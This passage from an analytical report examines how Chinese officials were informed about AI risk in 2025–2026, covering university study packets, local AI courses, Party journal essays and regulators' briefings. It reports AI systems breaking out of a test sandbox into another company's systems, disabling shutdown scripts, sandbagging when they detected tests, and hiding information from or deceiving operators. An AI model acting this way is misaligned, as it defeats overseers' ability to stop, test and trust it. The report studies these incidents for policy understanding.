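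The bare reprint gave committee members both the passage on human control and the closing line on loss of control, while some official summaries of the speech left out one or both. But it did not explain either, or answer Xi's question about how people should get along with machines that begin to think.

Several sources were available before the meeting, including a Xinhua commentary on the part of the speech about risk, which Hunan's online study platform posted on 21 July. The reporters warn that biased algorithms could widen the digital divide, that "information cocoons" can trap people in a narrow range of content, and that misuse of data threatens privacy. They also want to prevent AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare, but they don't describe how that might happen. They assure readers that making AI trustworthy does not mean holding back its development.

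A study aid by the state broadcaster, which *Dangjian* posted a day later, is less useful on risk. It answers Xi's questions about AI with three of his own metaphors. Its response to the question about thinking machines is his description of AI as a "new engine" of economic growth, which doesn't really answer the question. On safety, it quotes his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, with laws and ethical standards as the reins. It omits his statements on human control and loss of control, so a committee member would have learned more about the danger from Jishou's unexplained reprint.

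The *People's Daily* website offered a ready-made packet on 24 July, with a summary of the speech, reactions to it, commentary and a section called "study guidance". The abstract of the guidance describes the long applause, the foreign guests who stood to shake Xi's hand, and how China suffered after missing earlier technological revolutions. Jishou's staff could easily have lengthened their own packet with this material without explaining any of the risks.

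### Beijing Normal University's explanation of loss of control

The propaganda department at Beijing Normal University gave its readers much more information. Its weekly study packet for 24 August 2026 is mostly about loyalty to the Party and the former leader Jiang Zemin, who was born a hundred years earlier, but the last item is a *People's Daily* essay on AI governance that explains what loss of control could mean.

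The essay argues that AI is becoming more general and more autonomous, so a problem in one place can spread through a complex system. If the system's goals depart from what people intend and nobody can intervene in time, the consequences could be serious and hard to predict. The essay cites experiments in which AI systems have shown tendencies to deceive people strategically, avoid intervention and protect themselves, and have hidden information from their operators or misled them. This has happened mainly in simulated tests so far, but the essay warns readers not to ignore it.

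This covers both senses of *shikong* (loss of control) and is close to how AI safety researchers outside China describe the problem. According to a later passage, applications built on similar models could all fail together if the models share a flaw.

Still, the experiments get only a few lines in an eight-page essay that is mostly about what China offers the world, such as open-source models and training for developing countries. The remedies include regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials supervised by a regulator), pilot projects and stricter rules for riskier uses, but none of these is designed for a system that deceives the people testing it.

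The two universities' packets drew on the same speech, but only one mentioned that AI systems had tried to avoid human intervention. Jishou's staff may not have been able to include the essay that mentioned this, because it probably came out after their meeting. Still, the comparison shows how much an official's knowledge of AI risk can depend on which article a propaganda office happens to add.

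These packets come from universities, so they are not evidence about ministries or county governments. University leaders are cadres too, but they work among researchers, and their staff may choose different readings than a county Party committee's staff would. The Fujian drug regulator's packet, which contained only texts by or about Xi, suggests that other bodies also reprint texts without explanation, though this is only one agency.

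The mathematics school at East China Normal University included Xi's January 2026 speech to the Central Party School in a packet for its Party members on 8 May, only eight days after *Qiushi* published it. The speech has one sentence on AI. The packet also included a government plan for using AI in education.

### A reading list after the 2025 Politburo session

Beijing Institute of Technology responded to the Politburo's AI session of 25 April 2025 with a reading list rather than just a reprint. Five days after the session, its propaganda department issued *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025) ("May Theory Study Guide for All Staff and Students"), with twelve required readings and three optional ones. The required readings also covered tree planting, trade unions and private business, but all three optional readings were about AI.

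| Reading | Status | Main subject | Material on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the Politburo session | Required | Self-reliance and growth | One paragraph |
| Report of Xi's visit to Shanghai | Required | Innovation and the AI industry | A request for "safe and reliable" products |
| Government opinions on digital education | Required | Technology in schools and universities | A clause on AI safety, with other rules on data and networks |
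| Gao Wen, "Seize the historic opportunity" | Optional | Growth and competition | The last of six recommendations |
| Rong Ke, on AI and high-quality development | Optional | Growth | A passage on trust near the end |
| An Weifu, on people as the purpose of AI | Optional | Whether AI can replace people | A brief dismissal of the "singularity" |

The clause in the education document is the most practical of these. It calls for schools and universities to have an AI safety system and to register algorithms and large models. The problems it lists are cyberattacks, information cocoons, "algorithmic hegemony" and addiction. A university administrator could act on most of that. The risk of students becoming dependent on AI is also much closer to the administrator's job than the risk of AI escaping human control.

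The report on Shanghai describes Xi's visit to an AI incubator, where he joined young developers discussing "the autonomous evolution of next-generation agents". Self-improving AI agents are among safety researchers' greatest worries, but the report presents the discussion as cheerful. Xi tells the developers that AI is a cause for the young, then tries on a pair of smart glasses.

Newspapers had published all three optional articles between late February and mid-April, before the Politburo session, so none could explain what Xi meant by "unprecedented" risks. The compilers had only five days and were probably looking for suitable existing articles.

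Gao writes that AI is moving from "weak" to "strong" forms, and that whoever achieves the breakthrough first will control future development. He treats very capable AI as something another country might develop before China does. His recommendation on ethics covers data security, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. He also wants research into how large models work and how to control their risks. This research could help against more serious failures, though he doesn't name any.

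Rong quotes Xi on risks that are "hard to foresee", but says data and algorithms are the core of AI safety. He calls for ethical standards, accountability and safety measures throughout research and use.

An comes closest to discussing AI that acts against people. He mentions the view that AI will one day surpass human intelligence and "rule" it, and replies that there is no evidence this has happened yet. He argues more broadly that AI is only a tool, that it imitates knowledge without creating any, and that it struggles to judge the right heat for frying an egg. He also suggests that machines may never pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. That suggestion now looks wrong, and it could leave officials with too little concern about autonomous systems.

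The guide also contains three articles by professors at the Central Party School, but they are about a campaign against extravagance and bureaucratic habits among officials. Readers at the university instead learned about AI from a computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher.

### Provincial leaders declare their agreement

Provincial leaders also had to respond to the session with *biaotai*, a public show of loyalty. *Directing AI*, a short report from Lingua Sinica, a publication linked to China Media Project, describes how leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions.

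Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to "build a new computing power system and accelerate AI+ initiatives". "AI+" is the government's programme for using AI throughout the economy. These promises suit a rich province with a large technology industry. A provincial government can show progress on them by building data centres, but it would be much harder for Wang to show that he had prevented an AI accident.

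Lingua Sinica quotes only Wang, and its summary of the session focuses on technological independence, so the three leaders may have said something about risk that the report left out. The report does show that a provincial leader could declare his agreement with Xi on AI by referring only to growth.

### AI courses for officials

Local AI courses in 2026 had much the same emphasis.

| Place | Audience and length | Teachers | Subjects reported |
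|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou | About 120 officials, three days in August | Xiamen University professors and industry experts | Large models, chips, one-person companies, making videos |
| Xiong'an | 40 officials, three days in November | Staff of a local AI training base | Prompts, images and video, AI agents, personal knowledge bases |
| Cheng'an county | More than 2,000 attendances over six evening sessions | Outside experts and local staff | Digital transformation of traditional industries (sixth session) |
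| Ma'anshan | Officials in the city Party School's main classes, length not reported | Officials, Party School teachers, academics and company heads | "AI+", new productive forces |

None of the four reports mentions a lesson on AI safety or gives a breakdown of class hours, so nobody can calculate the share of time spent on it. Organizers have good reason to tell reporters about new skills and new investment, so a lecturer on large models may well have spent half an hour on the models' failures without the newspaper reporting it. Even a full timetable would show only what the organizers planned to cover, not what the lecturer said or what officials remembered.

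The Fuzhou course took place at the municipal Party School, a month after Xi's Shanghai speech. Most of its students were deputy leaders responsible for AI and heads of the relevant departments, who could influence how the city used it. Zhu (2026) reports in *福州市人工智能专题培训班开班* ("Fuzhou AI Training Course Opens") that the lecturers analysed the opportunities in large models, AI agents and chips. The officials also practised making short videos with AI and using WorkBuddy, an AI office tool.

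Cheng'an county in Hebei province runs an "AI night school" so that officials can attend without missing work. For the sixth session, it invited Zhao Zhanbo, a finance professor at Peking University who also runs a research centre on insurance data. Zhao lectured for two hours on new productive forces and the digital transformation of traditional industries. The subject is reasonable for a county that wants to modernize its businesses, but a specialist in financial data is not an obvious choice to explain how an AI system might go wrong.

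Ma'anshan, a steel city in Anhui province, has the most ambitious programme. The report on the *Dangjian* website opens with a company manager praising local officials' knowledge of the AI industry, although the company chose the city to complement the research talent at its Nanjing headquarters. The city has included AI in its five-year plan for training officials and made it an important topic for Party committee study groups. Since 2025, more than 2,800 officials have visited local AI sites. The city also asked officials to suggest uses for AI and collected over 300 ideas, but the report mentions no similar effort to identify dangers.

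State companies also run their own courses. In November 2026, the Party School of China's state aero-engine company finished its fifth special class on AI, meant to take leading officials from "understanding AI" to "harnessing" it. That August, the agency that oversees central state companies opened a class on AI in scientific research. Yicai's *国务院国资委举办中央企业“AI for Science”人才特训班* (2026) ("State-Assets Regulator Holds 'AI for Science' Class for Central State Companies") reports that Tan Zuojun, a deputy head of the agency, asked students at the opening for a greater sense of urgency and wanted companies to adapt their organizations to AI faster.

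The Central Party School and the provincial schools ran none of these courses, so the courses are poor evidence of what senior officials learn. Cai Qi opened the Central Party School's autumn term on 29 August 2026, six weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai. Xinhua's report of Cai's remarks covers Xi's thought on Party building, loyalty and the economy, and does not mention AI. Students may still have had lectures on AI later in the term, since an opening speech sets the political theme and does not list the classes.

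### Officials' own use of AI

The Xiong'an course was the most practical of the four. According to the *Hebei Daily* report, officials turned photographs of their housing estates into ink paintings and pictures of a nearby lake into posters, then made videos from them. The central government is building Xiong'an as a new city near Beijing, and the city's leaders want every official there to receive AI training. One student, Li Xiang, who works on AI in a government office, concluded that using the tools well was like having several digital employees.

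Turning a holiday photograph into a video carries very little risk, but the course also taught officials to build personal knowledge bases, which let an AI model search a collection of documents and answer questions about them. If an official adds internal files and the model runs on a company's servers, government information could leave the office. The officials also learned to use AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. If an agent sends a letter with a false figure in it, someone has to take responsibility, and it is unclear from Li's comparison with employees who that should be.

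Neither the report nor those on Fuzhou, Cheng'an and Ma'anshan mention lessons on keeping secrets out of AI tools, checking their output or remaining responsible for decisions. In Ma'anshan, more than 80 contestants gave slide presentations and live demonstrations of how they used AI in government work, but that report does not mention whether the judges checked the results for errors. Officials may still receive such training, since offices may teach secrecy separately and teachers may have warned students in class.

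A course for company auditors shows what a lesson on confidential data could look like. The Shanghai National Accounting Institute scheduled the three-day class for June and October 2026 and gave data security and privacy as one reason for attending. Students learn to run AI models on their own company's computers and connect them to a private collection of documents, so that the data never leaves the company. Officials in Xiong'an could use the same method to keep the documents in their knowledge bases away from an outside provider, but someone would still have to check the AI's answers.

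## Loss of control in other Party journals and regulators' briefings

In the second half of 2026, writers for Party and state media and staff of China's internet regulator openly discussed how AI might escape human control, largely because of an accident at an American company. These discussions were better sources on the subject for officials than their AI courses or the three *Study Times* articles.

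Other Party journals and regulators' briefings mix three claims: that AI is only a tool, that an AI system can act outside its instructions, and that AI could escape human control for good. All three could be true at once, but some writers treat the first as a rebuttal of the other two.

Researchers outside China have tried to distinguish these ideas. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, separates "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, which covers only AI systems operating outside anyone's control. If a model breaks a rule and an engineer then switches it off, that doesn't count as loss of control under this definition. Chinese writers can use *shikong* both for that case and for a system outside anyone's control.

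### Yang Jianlei on AI as a production tool

In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*, ran a feature by three academics titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger"). Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer science professor at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote the opening article.

Yang writes that a large model compresses huge amounts of data, extracts patterns and uses them to make predictions about new situations. It simulates intelligent behaviour but has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. Yang rejects descriptions of AI as a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful "black box" and classifies it as a new "production tool". Marxists measure a society's productive forces by its tools.

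Yang calls the panic about "machines replacing humans" a confusion, as mistaken as the blind faith that algorithms can solve everything. Yang says both come from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang is probably worried that frightened officials would hold China back, since most of the article is about chips, electricity and industry.

But the fear Yang rejects is that AI will replace people, not that it will escape their control. Yang argues that AI will free people from dull and dangerous work and leave them in charge. This might reassure a clerk who expects to lose a job, but it would not reassure an engineer who doubts that the operators could stop a system in time.

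The word "tool" also fits awkwardly with other parts of the article. Yang says industrial machines have evolved from tools that passively carry out orders into "active collaborative agents" that perceive and decide. Yang also says robots are moving towards planning and carrying out complex tasks in the physical world. Near the end, Yang repeats Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which an ordinary tool would not normally need.

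Wang Xiaowei, the feature's next contributor, discusses control in another sense. Wang quotes Marx, who called machines organs of the human brain made by the human hand, and wants society to control technology so that the owners of capital can't use it to dominate people. Wang also mentions emotional attachment to chatbots, the loss of skills such as writing, and disappearing jobs.

### Zhong Yan on the July 2026 incident

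In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), an International Business Times report. On 24 July the *Qiushi* website published a response by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"). Zhong Yan is probably a pen name, since it sounds exactly like the Chinese for "honest advice" (忠言). The piece is credited to the website itself, so it carries less authority than an article in the printed journal.

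Zhong accepts OpenAI's explanation that the models were too focused on one goal, and illustrates it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very capable AI whose only goal is to make paper clips would use more and more of the Earth's materials, land and energy. It would remove whatever got in its way, without any ill will toward people.

Zhong concludes from this that an AI system with enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. Even if engineers could guarantee that every sentence it produced was safe, the overall result might not be. Many of China's AI rules concern the content AI products generate, and Zhong gives officials a good reason to check what the products do as well.

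Zhong then asks whether AI could really get out of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, put the probability of complete loss of control at 10% to 20% when he spoke in Shanghai in 2025. Elon Musk has warned that AI might threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong reports the disagreement but says more and more people consider loss of control a "real" risk.

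Zhong gives no time frame or method for Hinton's number, so readers mostly learn from it how worried one eminent scientist is. LeCun's objection works well against the idea that AI will crave power as people do, but it doesn't address Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which craves nothing. Zhong could have used that example to answer LeCun but does not.

The larger problem is that Zhong treats an incident in a test and the complete loss of control that Hinton describes as the same thing. The incident is strong evidence that AI can act outside its instructions, but much weaker evidence that AI could escape for good, because people found out what had happened within days and could investigate it.

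### Why a tool can still get out of control

Yang and Zhong disagree less than they seem to, because Yang describes what AI is and Zhong describes what it can do. To go beyond its instructions, a system needs a goal, some ability to find ways of reaching it, and the means to act, but it does not need consciousness. So even if Yang is right about the nature of AI, operators still have to worry about what it might do.

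Software doesn't need a mind to exceed its author's intentions. In 1988 an American graduate student released a self-copying program, far simpler than an AI system, that spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended. Administrators had to disconnect computers to contain it. They succeeded, so the case doesn't show that software can escape permanently. To do that, an AI system would have to keep running and finding resources while people tried to stop it. Whether a future system could do so depends on its abilities and on people's defences.

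"Tool" can also describe what the Party wants AI to be. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI *should* be a trusted tool, and Xinhua's commentary on the speech put this phrase next to a warning about loss of control. The warning makes sense only if AI might fail to be a trusted tool. Yang treats it as a fact that AI is a tool, so an official who read both texts could easily mistake the Party's aim for a guarantee.

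### The regulator's five risks

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the cybersecurity bureau at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, told state television about five AI risks. The broadcaster's report is *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI Currently Faces Five Main Safety Risks").

| Order | Risk | Wang Lihong's examples |
|---|---|---|
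| 1 | Built-in technical weakness | Opaque reasoning, errors from tiny changes in input, bias |
| 2 | Leaps in ability and "extreme" loss of control | AI that finds software flaws; agents that evade test limits and attack real systems |
| 3 | Fast-changing applications | Agents with broad permissions, unsafe plug-ins |
| 4 | Misuse | False information, dangerous biology, lower demand for labour |
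| 5 | "Technological hegemony" | Export controls, untrue test reports, the spread of foreign values |

Wang Lihong put loss of control second, whereas many Chinese authors leave it until last. Wang also gave evidence, saying that several large technology companies had recently disclosed incidents, which was a strong statement for an official at a press conference.

Wang's use of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控) was also confusing. The term suggests something worse than the incidents Wang described, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators allowed, but Wang did not define it. An official could conclude either that the extreme case had already happened or that the incidents were an early warning of it. The second reading is more plausible, because Wang called the risk "emerging" and urged high vigilance.

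Wang's third risk also concerns AI agents, but in the examples the threat comes from attackers. One example is OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer. A criminal who took over such an agent could use it to steal files or attack other machines. The OpenAI models, by contrast, had found a forbidden way to do the task they were given. Restricting an agent's permissions helps with both problems, but catching the criminal helps only with hijacked agents.

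### The technical framework of September 2026

Two weeks later, TC260, the standards committee behind the 2024 framework, gave a more exact account under the regulator's guidance. In the sentence that introduces the risks, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls AI a "technical tool" for developing productive forces and says that it might even leave human control, so the committee evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

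The drafters treat behaviour that "departs from expectations" as a risk inside the model. A model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. They cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that, once they detected a test, performed worse on purpose or covered up what they had done. They conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests, which regulators rely on to decide whether products are safe.

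The preface comes closest to the idea of permanent escape. In it, TC260 writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. The committee also wants research into shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. Its principle on preventing loss of control ends with Xi's phrase on human control.

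They class unexpected behaviour by a model as an endogenous risk and AI leaving human control as a derivative one. This probably explains why Zhang Hongshi listed systems going out of control among derivative risks.

The framework is not binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen also said the new version gives agents their own category because what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world.

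Officials who read only the release notice would have missed most of this. The notice, 求是网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), repeats "safe and controllable" and does not mention loss of control.

### Hu Naying's caution and Zhang Hongshi's duties

Hu Naying distinguished most carefully between misbehaving AI and runaway AI. Hu helps lead AI safety work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Xinhua's daily newspaper published Hu's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A Warning from AI That Oversteps") on 28 October.

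Hu writes that the recent incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. Apparent deception does not prove that a model has human intentions, but it can still cause real harm. Hu calls what happened "behavioural overstepping" (行为越界), a clearer term than *shikong* because it doesn't suggest that people have lost the ability to intervene.

Hu also distinguishes between causes. Sometimes a person tricks the model, sometimes the model finds a forbidden route on its own, and sometimes engineers leave access open by mistake. Some of the tests ran without the protections that public products have, so their results don't apply directly to everyday use. But Hu points out that agents are moving into finance, energy and factories, where one unauthorized step can affect many other systems.

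Hu's advice is concrete enough for an office manager to use, and the officials in Xiong'an who learned to use AI agents could have applied all of it. Hu warns that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network. Hu also says that a person should confirm any operation involving money, important data or production equipment, and that testers should reassess a system after a major update or when it gains new tools or permissions.

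Zhang Hongshi's article of 1 December explains less and focuses more on administrative measures. Zhang wants agencies to hold regular emergency drills and assign safety duties to particular posts. He also wants companies to build safety assessments into development and operation, and regulators to list forbidden practices and control which high-risk applications may enter use. Zhang names no incident or foreign company, although the summer's events could have shown readers why drills might be needed.

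| Text | AI is only a tool | AI can act outside its instructions | AI could escape for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, June | Yes | No example | Not discussed |
| Zhong Yan, July | Says only that AI has no ill will | Yes, from the OpenAI incident | Reports both sides, calls loss of control "real" |
| Wang Lihong, September | Not discussed | Yes, from several incidents | Perhaps, as "extreme" loss of control |
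| TC260, September | Yes, a "technical tool" | Yes, with three kinds of behaviour | It may leave human control; permanence not specified |
| Hu, October | Finds no proof of consciousness | Yes, including in CAICT's tests | Incidents do not show general loss of control |
| Zhang Hongshi, December | Not discussed | Mentions systems out of control, without an example | Unclear |

### Blaming American companies

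Zhong's answer to the question in the title is largely the United States. Zhong says that American policy leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and offers the July incident as proof. (The European Union gets the opposite criticism, that strict regulation hurts innovation.)

This doesn't follow from Zhong's own explanation. If the cause was a single-minded goal combined with powerful tools, a model trained in Hangzhou could do the same. Zhong doesn't identify a gap in American rules that made the accident possible, or a Chinese rule that would have prevented it.

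The Ministry of State Security put more weight on the models' nationality in its notice of 5 August, *警惕AI“自作主张”！* (2026) ("Beware of AI Acting on Its Own!"). It described closed AI models as black boxes that users cannot supervise, and pointed out that the investigators had needed a Chinese open model after American ones failed. It advised the public not to casually use foreign AI tools of unknown origin. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published earlier in the *Global Times*, made a similar case and quoted experts on the value of China's open approach.

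Hugging Face did use a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, but, as Chen and colleagues also report, only because the American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused. A model that refuses less often is useful in an emergency but may be just as useful to a criminal. GLM-5.2's help with the investigation does not show that it would have stayed inside the test. TC260's drafters are more balanced. They say that outsiders find closed models hard to audit, but that users may remove an open model's protections and its developers cannot repair every copy.

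As a fifth risk, Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of inventing test reports to smear other countries' models. This accusation could do more damage than criticism of OpenAI. Some foreign tests may well be unfair, but much of what is known about AI overstepping its limits comes from tests. If a foreign laboratory found that a Chinese model hid its abilities, officials would have a ready excuse to ignore the result.

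Specialists in China also call for better safety testing at home. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, says that China urgently needs regular professional tests for polluted training data, hidden backdoors and weak safety guardrails. Hu writes that Chinese methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release need improvement. Hu also reports that CAICT's own tests found that some advanced models would attack real systems under certain conditions, but does not say who made the models.

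The China News Service report *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) ("AI Safety Risks Stand Out") covers a forum held in Beijing on 25 July. Zeng Yi of Renmin University said there that a research team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, and that many risks might therefore still be hidden.

Even the more nationalistic texts contain advice that applies to Chinese products. Zhong asks leading AI companies worldwide to add guardrails, and wants clear limits on what agents may decide. The Ministry of State Security tells officials never to put secret or internal material into any online AI tool, Chinese or foreign.

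Blaming American companies therefore probably does little to weaken regulators' requirements for Chinese developers. It is more likely to mislead officials who buy and use AI into thinking that choosing a Chinese product is enough to ensure safety. Zhong, Wang Lihong, Hu and Zhang Hongshi do not name any Chinese model that has overstepped its limits, so their articles and briefings offer those officials no counterexample.
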